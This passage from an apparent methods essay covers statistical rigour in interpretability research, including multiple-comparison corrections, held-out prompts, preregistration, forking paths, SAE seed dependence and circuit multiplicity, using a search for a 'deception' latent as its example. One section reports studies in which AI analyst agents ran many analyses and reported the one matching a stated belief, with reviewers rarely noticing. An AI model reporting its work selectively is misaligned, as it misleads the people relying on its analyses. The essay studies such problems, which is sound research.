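| True correlation | Makes the top 20 on 50 prompts | Also passes on the other 100 | Passes both stages with 100 discovery and 50 confirmation prompts | Passes one Bonferroni-corrected search on all 150 |
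|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 48% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 33% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 77% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Almost all the loss happens in the discovery stage. Using more of the prompts there and keeping more finalists both help a great deal. With 50 discovery prompts and 10,000 finalists, a latent with a true correlation of 0.6 would pass both stages about 84% of the time instead of 33%, even though the confirmation test would have to be much stricter.

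A single corrected search does better than either split, so a researcher who only wants to know whether any latent correlates with deception should not divide the prompts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise researchers to consider a corrected analysis of the whole brain before a more selective one. Splitting is worthwhile when the researcher wants an unbiased estimate of a latent's correlation, or plans an intervention that would take too long to run on 34 million latents. Splitting also allows a search that no formula could correct for, such as one where the researcher tried several scores, read hundreds of labels and followed a hunch.

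*Cross-validation* recovers some of the lost data by swapping the two sets and repeating the analysis. The researcher also has to repeat the selection each time, and will usually get a different list of selected latents. The combined result is therefore evidence about how well the search procedure works rather than about any particular latent.

### How held-out prompts can fail

Dividing by 20 is justified if the confirmation prompts are independent of the discovery prompts and nothing learned from the confirmation prompts affects what the researcher tests, but both conditions are easy to break.

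If all 150 prompts come from ten templates and the researcher divides them at random, nearly every template will appear in both sets, so a latent that matched a template's wording will match it again. The researcher can avoid this by assigning whole templates to one set or the other. Similarly, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing brain-scan data by scanning run, because the noise in one image resembles the noise in the next.

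Even then, counting every prompt as a separate observation can overstate the evidence, a mistake known as pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. If 100 confirmation prompts come from ten new templates, in the worst case the finalists could need a correlation of about 0.84 instead of 0.30 to pass.

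Confirmation prompts can share a confound with the search prompts. If the word "secret" appears in 80% of the deceptive prompts and 10% of the honest ones in both the search and confirmation sets, a latent for that word will have a correlation of about 0.70 with deception in each. The second result may make the researcher more confident in the wrong explanation, that the latent represents deception.

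A researcher who reads the confirmation prompts before naming a latent can choose a name that happens to fit them. Trying several names and reporting the best has a similar effect. Testing five labels instead of one for each of 20 finalists raises the number of tests from 20 to 100, which raises the expected number of false positives at a threshold of 0.0025 from 0.05 to 0.25.

If all 20 finalists fail, a researcher may test the next 20 on the same confirmation prompts. After ten rounds the researcher has run 200 tests, and the probability of at least one false positive is about 39% if the tests are independent. The same thing happens when ten research groups each test 20 latents on one public set of deception prompts, although no single group would notice. Researchers who expect to need several rounds can divide the 5% error rate among them in advance or write new prompts for each round.

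### Prompts from the same source and prompts of a different kind

New prompts can differ from the old ones a little or a lot, and the two kinds of test catch different errors. The researcher might draw more examples from the same collection, or move from prompts about car dealers who hide faults to prompts about students who invent excuses, spies with cover stories and children who deny breaking a vase.

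| What the latent tracks | New prompts from the same source | Prompts of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a chance match) | Correlation falls to about zero | Correlation falls to about zero |
| A word or style common in the deceptive prompts | Stays the same | Falls if the new prompts break the link |
| Deception by salespeople only | Stays the same | Falls outside sales |
| Deception in general | Stays the same | Stays high |

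It is best to start with fresh prompts from the same source as the originals, because a failure there has fewer explanations. Either the latent was probably a chance match, or the test had too few prompts. If a researcher starts with prompts about spies and broken vases instead, a failure could also mean that the original match came from a confound, or that the latent represents a narrower kind of deception than expected.

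A confound can also survive a change of topic. If liars in all these settings sound nervous, a latent for nervous language would still match the deceptive examples. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore recommends testing a latent's description on new positive examples and on *hard negatives*, which lack the property but resemble examples that have it. For deception, these might include a nervous but truthful witness, an honest car dealer and someone who keeps a secret without lying about it.

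### HypotheSAEs, a complete pipeline

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built several of these precautions into a method called HypotheSAEs. They used it to study collections of text, not the inner workings of a language model. Their autoencoders learn from embeddings, which represent each text as a single vector, and the aim is to find out what predicts an outcome such as the number of clicks on a headline. The method works as follows:

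1. Train a dictionary on one part of the data, using a validation set to choose its size.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
3. Show a language model ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the label that best separates strong from weak activations on a larger sample.
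4. Have another language model read texts from a held-out set and mark which ones fit each label.
5. Fit a new regression that predicts the outcome from these marks, and accept the labels that pass at 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

The dictionaries were small, with 32 to 4,096 latents. Some headlines appeared in several of the website's experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline was in both the training and held-out sets. They also kept all excerpts from the same speech in one set.

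The final test uses the label and ignores the latent's activations, so a latent that predicts the outcome well can still fail if its label is poor. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a poor label can matter. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, ignoring its sign, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

$$|S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{latent}}| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(P(\text{label does not fit}),\, P(\text{latent inactive}))}$$

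Here precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label. If both are 0.84 and the property is rare, the two differences can be up to about 0.17 apart. In the headline data, 14 of the 15 accepted labels had a difference of 0.16 or less, so an error of that size could have eliminated the effect. The limit is a reason to write accurate labels, but it can't replace the test on held-out text.

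Movva and colleagues tried the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches from 2005–07. In each case 15 of the 20 labels passed, or 45 of 60 in total. With three other methods, 24, 23 and 20 labels passed. If no label had predicted anything, 60 tests at this threshold would have produced about 0.15 false positives, so chance cannot explain the result. The 15 labels that failed were not necessarily chance matches. A label can also fail because it describes its latent badly, or because it repeats another label, since the regression includes all 20 at once.

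In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 labels passed. Of these, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for a list of partisan phrases from an earlier study, so most of them captured more than the known differences in vocabulary.

With about 12,000 held-out excerpts, even tiny differences can pass. One accepted label was for speeches about economic growth, which were only one percentage point more likely to be Republican than other speeches. Another was for the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", and speeches containing it were 30 points more likely to be Republican. But Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and members of the majority handle much of the routine business in which that phrase occurs. The held-out speeches came from the same Congress, so they could not reveal this confound. The association might well reverse in speeches from the next Congress,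 which Democrats controlled.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that the regression in step 2 can account for other variables when selecting latents. For example, a researcher could include whether a speech was procedural and look for latents that predict party beyond what that variable predicts. As with Templeton and colleagues' negative prompts, this only helps with confounds the researcher has thought of.

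### What to fix before the confirmation test

Separate prompts offer little protection against false discoveries if the researcher can change the test after seeing the results. *Preregistration* means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that treat language models as participants in behavioural experiments, and much of it also applies to studies of latents.

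The case for preregistration comes largely from psychology. Vaccaro cites a project that repeated a large number of published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, though it is probably not the only cause. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, but this is weaker evidence because researchers who preregister may study different questions.

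For the deception search, the researcher would need to settle at least the following:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model asserts something that its instructions show to be false. Two people label each answer without seeing any activations, and the researcher drops answers on which they disagree. |
| Prompt source | 100 prompts with no shared templates, by a writer who has not seen the discovery prompts or the finalists |
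| Model, dictionary and layer | Exact versions of the model and the 34-million-latent dictionary, at the middle layer |
| Score | Correlation between a latent's maximum activation on a prompt and the deception label |
| Threshold | p below 0.0025, with the same sign as on the discovery prompts |
| Finalists | 20 latents, listed by number |
| Intervention and expected direction | Setting the latent to zero makes deceptive answers less common, and does so more than for each of three equally active control latents |
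| Stopping rule | One analysis after all 100 prompts, with no further prompts if the result is close |

Fixing the expected direction in advance matters because a researcher could explain almost any result afterwards. If removing the latent made deception more common, the researcher could say it was really a latent for guilt. Requiring a latent to pass an intervention test as well as a correlation test does not call for a stricter threshold, because an unrelated latent would have to pass both. The intervention test also addresses the discrepancy that Guo and colleagues found between associations and the effects of interventions.

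Instead of fixing the number of prompts, a researcher could use a confidence sequence like Asiaee's to check the results after every prompt and decide whether to stop, as long as they choose the method in advance. Vaccaro also allows plans with several stages if the researcher writes the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, a rule could be to switch to harder test items if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%.

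The template also includes the history of the pilot work, such as how many versions of a prompt the researcher tried. This partly answers the objection that a researcher could explore widely and then preregister only the version that worked, though a dishonest researcher could still lie about the history. If an honest researcher tests the finalists on new prompts, reporting the history doesn't change the error rate, but it lets readers see how large a search the finalists came from.

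### Data that do not exist yet

A harder problem is that anyone with access to a model can run the confirmation prompts before registering the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that preregistration protects against this only if the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan. For research that uses language models to label data, they propose committing to a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

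The idea was tested on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. A combination of prompt and settings counted as a hack if it led the model to call at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time. Across 20 models and 11 such combinations, 73.9% of the hacks on the first task and 72.7% on the second did not work on the next model. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven hacks failed.

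Retesting alone may explain part of this. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of runs. A hack that worked only by luck would therefore fail to repeat about 69% of the time on any model, old or new.

The proposal does not transfer directly to latents, because a new model needs a new dictionary, where the finalists' index numbers refer to different latents. A researcher could preregister the search procedure and rerun all of it on the new model, which would test whether the procedure finds such latents in general. To confirm particular latents, it is more practical to have someone else write the confirmation prompts after the plan is public.

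### Does a fixed plan get in the way of discovery?

Some of the most interesting results in this field, such as Templeton and colleagues' latent for internal conflict, were surprises that no one would have listed in advance. Vaccaro takes seriously the worry that compulsory preregistration could discourage this kind of work. But researchers can still explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory and test them separately before claiming more.

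The argument for dividing the significance threshold by 20 holds however the researcher chose the 20 finalists. The researcher can try every layer, switch scores halfway through, read labels and pursue odd latents without raising the confirmation test's error rate, as long as that test is fixed before the confirmation prompts are used. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* separates these stages by calling a latent a "candidate" after the search, "validated" after it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only after interventions as well.

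Even with a fixed plan, the researcher may notice a flaw in the confirmation prompts after seeing the results, such as a word that appears only in the deceptive ones. Vaccaro accepts departures from the plan if researchers disclose and justify them. It would be safer to report the planned result, correct the prompts and run the test again on a new set.

Another objection, from Horton and colleagues, is that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of variations and leave no record of them. Low costs also make it easier to test a finding on fresh data. A neuroscientist who has used up a set of scans must bring people back to the scanner, while a researcher studying latents can often get another hundred prompts in an afternoon.

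## Hidden analysis choices in open-ended search and in targeted tests

A researcher who scores 16,384 latents has obviously run many tests. When a researcher expects a particular latent to matter and runs a single test on it, that counts as one test, with nothing to correct for, only if the data had no influence on the choice of test.

### One reported test can stand for many

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made this argument about published research in psychology. *Forking paths* are defensible analysis choices that a researcher would have made differently if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken write the data as y, the choices as φ and the resulting test as T, and distinguish four procedures:

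| Procedure | Notation | Example from a test of one deception latent |
|---|---|---|
| Only one test is possible | T(y) | There is one set of prompts and one way to score it |
| The researcher picks the test in advance | T(y; φ) | A written plan names the prompts and the score |
| The data influence the choice of test | T(y; φ(y)) | The latent seems to differ mainly on sales prompts, so the researcher tests those |
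| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The researcher tests every kind of prompt and reports the smallest p-value |

Gelman and Loken argue that letting the data influence the choice of test invalidates the p-value, even if the researcher runs only one test. Researchers suspected of fishing often say they ran only one, and Gelman and Loken believe them. The problem remains because a p-value depends on what would happen if the experiment were repeated. In some repetitions, the latent would have differed on family prompts instead, so the researcher would have tested those.

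Suppose a latent is unrelated to deception, and the prompts cover four settings: shops, offices, families and games. The researcher tests all the prompts together if the overall difference looks clear, and otherwise tests the setting where the difference looks clearest. The researcher runs only one test on each data set, at a threshold of 0.05, but the probability of a false positive is about 20%. With seven independent tests to choose from, the probability would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%.

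Gelman and Loken discuss a study that reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and that counting days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile was standard practice. But a similar study, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. A difference in red alone, in pink alone or only among students would also have fitted the theory. One scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones, so having the hypothesis in advance does not determine which test to run.

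Researchers can be criticised for tests they never ran, because using a p-value already means reasoning about data that nobody collected. Gelman and Loken admit that this criticism is somewhat paradoxical. In practice, outsiders can't count the tests that researchers might have run, so they can't calculate how misleading the p-value is. These hidden choices weaken the evidence for a finding but don't show that it is false. They also matter much less when effects are large and measurements precise, since a difference of six standard errors would be surprising even as the largest in a million tests.

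Preparing the data also involves hidden choices. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman sees little difference between these and choices about the analysis itself. For a deception latent, the data choices include dropping ambiguous answers and truncating long prompts.

### The choices in each style of research

Exploratory searches and targeted tests both involve forking paths, but at different points.

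| Decision | Exploratory search | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Any latent that separates the two groups | The concept's definition, such as whether a misleading omission counts as deception |
| Prompts | Sources, templates and exclusions | The same, often with a matching "corrupted" version of each prompt |
| Where to look | Layer | Site, such as a layer, a token position or one attention head |
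| Tool | Dictionary width, sparsity and random seed | Type of ablation, such as setting an activation to zero or to its average |
| Measure | Score, such as Cohen's *d* or AUROC | Metric, such as accuracy or the probability of one answer |
| When to stop | Cut-off for the shortlist | After a set number of prompts, or once the result looks clear |
| Number of tests on record | At least the size of the dictionary | Usually one |

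An open-ended search tests a known number of latents, so the researcher can correct for that number. If the researcher also records the layers, widths and seeds tried, the correction can cover those too. When a program makes all the choices, the researcher can shuffle the labels and rerun the whole search, including the step that picks the best layer. A targeted test is often harder to correct because the alternatives are analyses the researcher would have run if the data had looked different, and these don't appear in any log.

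An open-ended search can still hide analysis choices. Suppose the search and a targeted test each had 100 independent, unreported alternatives. Correcting for them would raise the number of prompts needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 from 320 to about 430 for a search of 16,384 latents, and from 85 to about 200 for a single targeted test. The search needs a smaller proportional increase because its threshold is already strict. Without the correction, at least one false positive would be almost certain in both cases.

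### How much a search depends on the dictionary

A dictionary's latents depend partly on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose measured how much by pairing each latent in one dictionary with a unique partner in another that differed only in its seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

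In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42%. For most latents in the Llama dictionary, a researcher using the other seed would therefore have found no close equivalent.

Some unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague label. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to illustrate the contrast. A latent's absence from a second dictionary therefore doesn't prove that it was spurious.

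The overlap depends on more than dictionary size. In Pythia, it fell as more latents were active at once and rose with longer training. In GPT-2, autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK autoencoders.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar latents in neighbouring layers are therefore weaker corroboration than they appear, because the shared seed may explain part of the similarity.

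The sparsity setting can change what the latents mean. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known directions, with 11 active at a time on average. An autoencoder that allowed 11 active latents recovered all the directions. When it allowed 5, every latent also included parts of other directions that tended to occur with its own. When it allowed 18, many latents were still correct.

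The dictionary with 5 active latents had a lower reconstruction error than the true directions at the same sparsity (2.73 compared with 4.88). A researcher who chose dictionaries by reconstruction error would therefore prefer the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from further tests on language models that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents. If they are right, a "deception" latent in such a dictionary could partly represent sales talk because the two often occur together, which would make confounded matches more likely.

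### Thousands of defensible analyses of one behaviour

For targeted work, the most direct evidence comes from *circuits*. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that is supposed to account for one behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit behind the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, and varied seven choices:

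- the method for scoring connections
- the type of ablation
- the way of corrupting the prompts
- the metric
- the threshold for keeping a connection
- the wording of the prompts
- the sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the grid. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. More than half of these returned no circuit under the threshold rule. For the other 7,561, a fixed program converted each circuit into a claim about which layers contributed most and how many components took part, which produced nine different claims.

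Two combinations picked at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. If all nine claims had been equally common, the figure would have been about 89%. The most common claim (41% of the total) was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers.

Agreeing on a single choice in advance would not help much:

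| What is held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Way of corrupting the prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

The last row shows that much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of 10 connections with circuits of 10,000. Circuit size is a result of the analysis, though, rather than a researcher's choice. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed less often than random sets of connections, which disagreed 42.3% of the time.

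When size was not held fixed, the result reversed, and disagreement was higher for discovered circuits (73.2%) than for random ones (67.7%). A random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always leads to the same claim, which means only the smaller sizes give an informative comparison. For circuits of 10 to 200 connections, disagreement was 34–58% for discovered circuits and 64–73% for random ones. The methods detect something real about the model, but not enough to determine which layers matter.

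These figures come from one model and one task, and Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, while most researchers probably stay close to the defaults. The threshold rule discarded almost no circuits for one metric and 78% for another, so one metric accounts for more than half of the results.

Circuit discovery is also only partly a targeted test, because the researcher names the behaviour in advance but the algorithm then searches all the connections. The 73.2% figure shows how much defensible choices can change an answer about a fixed behaviour. It is not a false-positive rate, and a test of one named component could be more or less stable.

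### Noise between prompts

Analysis choices matter more when the measurements are noisy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. They measured importance by patching in the signal from a corrupted prompt and recording how the output changed. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this effect across prompts was often about half its average. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

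Researchers find a circuit by averaging these effects over a sample of prompts and keeping the strongest connections, so a different sample can give a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the discovery each time. On average across three models and three tasks, two circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either one. This variation would exist even if every researcher followed the same plan.

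Changing the plan made the overlap even smaller. On a task about completing a range of years, one configuration for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a circuit of 10 connections, only three of which appeared in the 28-connection median circuit of the seven configurations tried. On the name-completion task, another configuration's circuit shared only one connection with the median circuit. That result is less informative, because none of the seven circuits reproduced the model's answer on more than about a third of the prompts.

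Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### When different circuits do the same job

Two circuits can have different connections and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction with three data samples. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, as though the models had specialised.

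When the researchers tested the circuits on one another's data, the apparent specialisation disappeared. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that appeared under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a real difference in six small models that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules and that used different components for each.

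This partly answers Mahale, who used the same measures of agreement and got a different result. Two of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their accuracies alone would produce almost exactly that much agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement), so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the data but kept one discovery algorithm and one threshold per model, while Mahale also changed the method. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time.

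Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuit evaluations differ in a way readers could easily miss. Some keep only the connections in the circuit, while others keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Which style produces more true discoveries

The share of discoveries that are true depends on how many hypotheses were true to begin with. If π is that proportion, the share is

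$$\text{share true} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

where power is the probability of detecting a real effect. The following inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true proportions in interpretability research. Power is 0.8 throughout.

| Scenario | True discoveries | False discoveries | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of 1,000,000 latents, 100 of them real, α = 0.001 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
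| 1,000 targeted tests, 300 of the hypotheses true, α = 0.05 | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| The same tests when forking paths raise α to 0.3 | 240 | 210 | 53% |

Seven independent alternatives would produce an α of 0.3. Even with that much flexibility, a much larger share of discoveries from targeted tests would be true, because those tests start from hypotheses that are 3,000 times as likely to be true. The comparison favors the search by assuming that hidden choices don't raise its α. If they also raised it sixfold, only 1.3% of the search's discoveries would be true. The comparison also slightly underrates the flexible targeted tests, because it leaves out the real effects that flexibility would help them detect.

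However, the ranking is easy to reverse. An α of 0.001 is far too lenient for a million tests. The table below shows the effect of lowering α and adding enough prompts to keep power at 0.8 for latents with a true correlation of 0.3.

| α for the search | Prompts needed | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 180 | 7% |
| 0.00007 | 245 | 53% |
| 0.000012 | 290 | 87% |
| 0.00000005 (Bonferroni) | 420 | 99.9% |

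With about 65 extra prompts, the search matches the flexible targeted tests, and with about 110 it matches the strict ones. The search can also overtake the targeted tests if their hypotheses are less plausible than the researcher thinks. The flexible tests, with α at 0.3, fall to 7% when only 3% of their hypotheses are true, and the strict tests, with α at 0.05, fall to 7% when only 0.5% are true. The original search would reach 53% if many more latents tracked the behaviour, about 1,400 of the million.

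The two styles also work well in sequence. If the researcher puts all 1,080 discoveries from the lenient search through a confirmation test at a threshold of 0.05, about 64 real latents and 50 false ones would pass, so 56% of those that pass would be real. With a threshold of 0.001 and enough prompts to keep the same power, only one false latent would probably pass.

All of these shares count confounded matches as true discoveries.

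### What AI agents reveal about forking paths

Until recently, the only way to see many of the ways researchers could analyze the same data was to give it to dozens of research teams. In 2026, several groups used AI agents in place of the teams. Their data came mostly from the social sciences and finance, not from the internals of neural networks, but the agents left a record of every step.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. One question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents tended to report positive effects if their stated belief was pro-immigration and negative effects if it was anti-immigration.

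The two groups had nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap between their results grew as they reacted to what they found. When two agents found almost the same small negative association, one treated it as the answer, while the other took it as a sign of differences between countries and added controls. Either response would look sensible in a paper. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relationship.

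Each of these agents ran 100 analyses and reported one, which is fishing in Gelman and Loken's sense, but little in the reports showed it. Across four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Panels of human experts reviewed a subsample of 40 reports, and 31 passed with a majority of the panel. Each run cost about $1.68.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 runs of AI agents on three data sets. Among analyses that passed an audit, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to look for support. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

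AI agents analyzing the same data may not settle on one analysis, even after seeing reviews and examples. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents study trends in one stock-market fund, and the answers often depended on a single choice. Trading volume rose by 6.1% a year when agents measured it in dollars and fell by 4.6% when they measured it in shares. Written reviews from other agents barely reduced the spread of answers. Showing the agents five top-rated reports led 87% of those using dollars to switch to shares, but it also led 68% of those using shares to switch to dollars.

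The agents also explored less than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study measured relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks involving sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to an expert baseline at distinguishing concepts but were well behind it at steering. Success depended more on careful hypothesis testing than on how much they explored. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the output of such agents can vary substantially from run to run. If a deception search cost as much as one of Miao and colleagues' runs, a researcher could repeat it 50 times for $84 and publish the most striking result.

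### Reporting every defensible analysis

The same low cost makes it practical to report all the versions. In a *multiverse analysis*, as *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes it, the researcher lists the decisions that could vary, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense and runs the rest. For a targeted test of whether removing a latent reduces deception, the list might be:

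| Decision | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Definition of deception | False statements only, or misleading omissions too |
| Prompts | Three sets by different writers |
| Where to remove the latent | The whole text, or the answer only |
| Type of removal | Set the activation to zero, or to its average |
| Outcome | Share of deceptive answers, or probability of the honest one |

This makes 48 versions. If deception falls in nearly all of them, the result does not depend on a lucky choice. If it falls only in the 24 that exclude misleading omissions, the latent may be more closely related to outright lies than to deception in general.

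The 48 results share data, so the researcher can't get a p-value just by counting the significant ones. The researcher can test them jointly by also removing an equally active control latent in every version. For each prompt, the researcher randomly decides, with equal probability, whether to swap the results for the two latents, and does the same in every version that uses that prompt. Repeating this many times shows how large the median effect tends to be when the two latents are equivalent. In one published study that Gao and Xiao reanalysed, all 216 versions had an effect in the same direction and only 30% were significant individually, but a joint test was significant (p = 0.035).

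Gao and Xiao's agents reanalysed ten published studies in this way, at a median cost of $56 per study. The share of versions that supported the original conclusion ranged from zero to 78%. Gao and Xiao caution that this share counts near-identical versions separately and omits any version that no agent proposed.

An exploratory search needs a different comparison because a latent in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. The researcher could run the full search in each dictionary and compare how well the winning latents separate the same confirmation prompts. Mahale suggests summarizing claims about mechanisms by the share of versions that lead to the most common claim. Mahale's most lenient standard required 80%, but the circuits in GPT-2 small reached 41%.

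The result of a multiverse analysis also depends on which versions someone chooses to include. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that there is no single correct multiverse. For example, if half the versions used an ablation too weak to change anything, a real effect would look fragile. A list of choices written in advance can also miss some that nobody recognized as choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) therefore extracts decisions from the analysis code, including "silent" ones that the written report never mentions.

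Agreement between versions does not rule out a confound they all share, and it can't replace new data. Gelman and Loken thought preregistration was hardly possible for most of their own projects, which often used public data they already knew well. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend following an open-ended analysis with a preregistered replication. They describe a group of psychologists who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then collected a new sample before publishing. The psychologists had estimated a better than 99% chance that the replication would succeed, but its p-value was 0.59.
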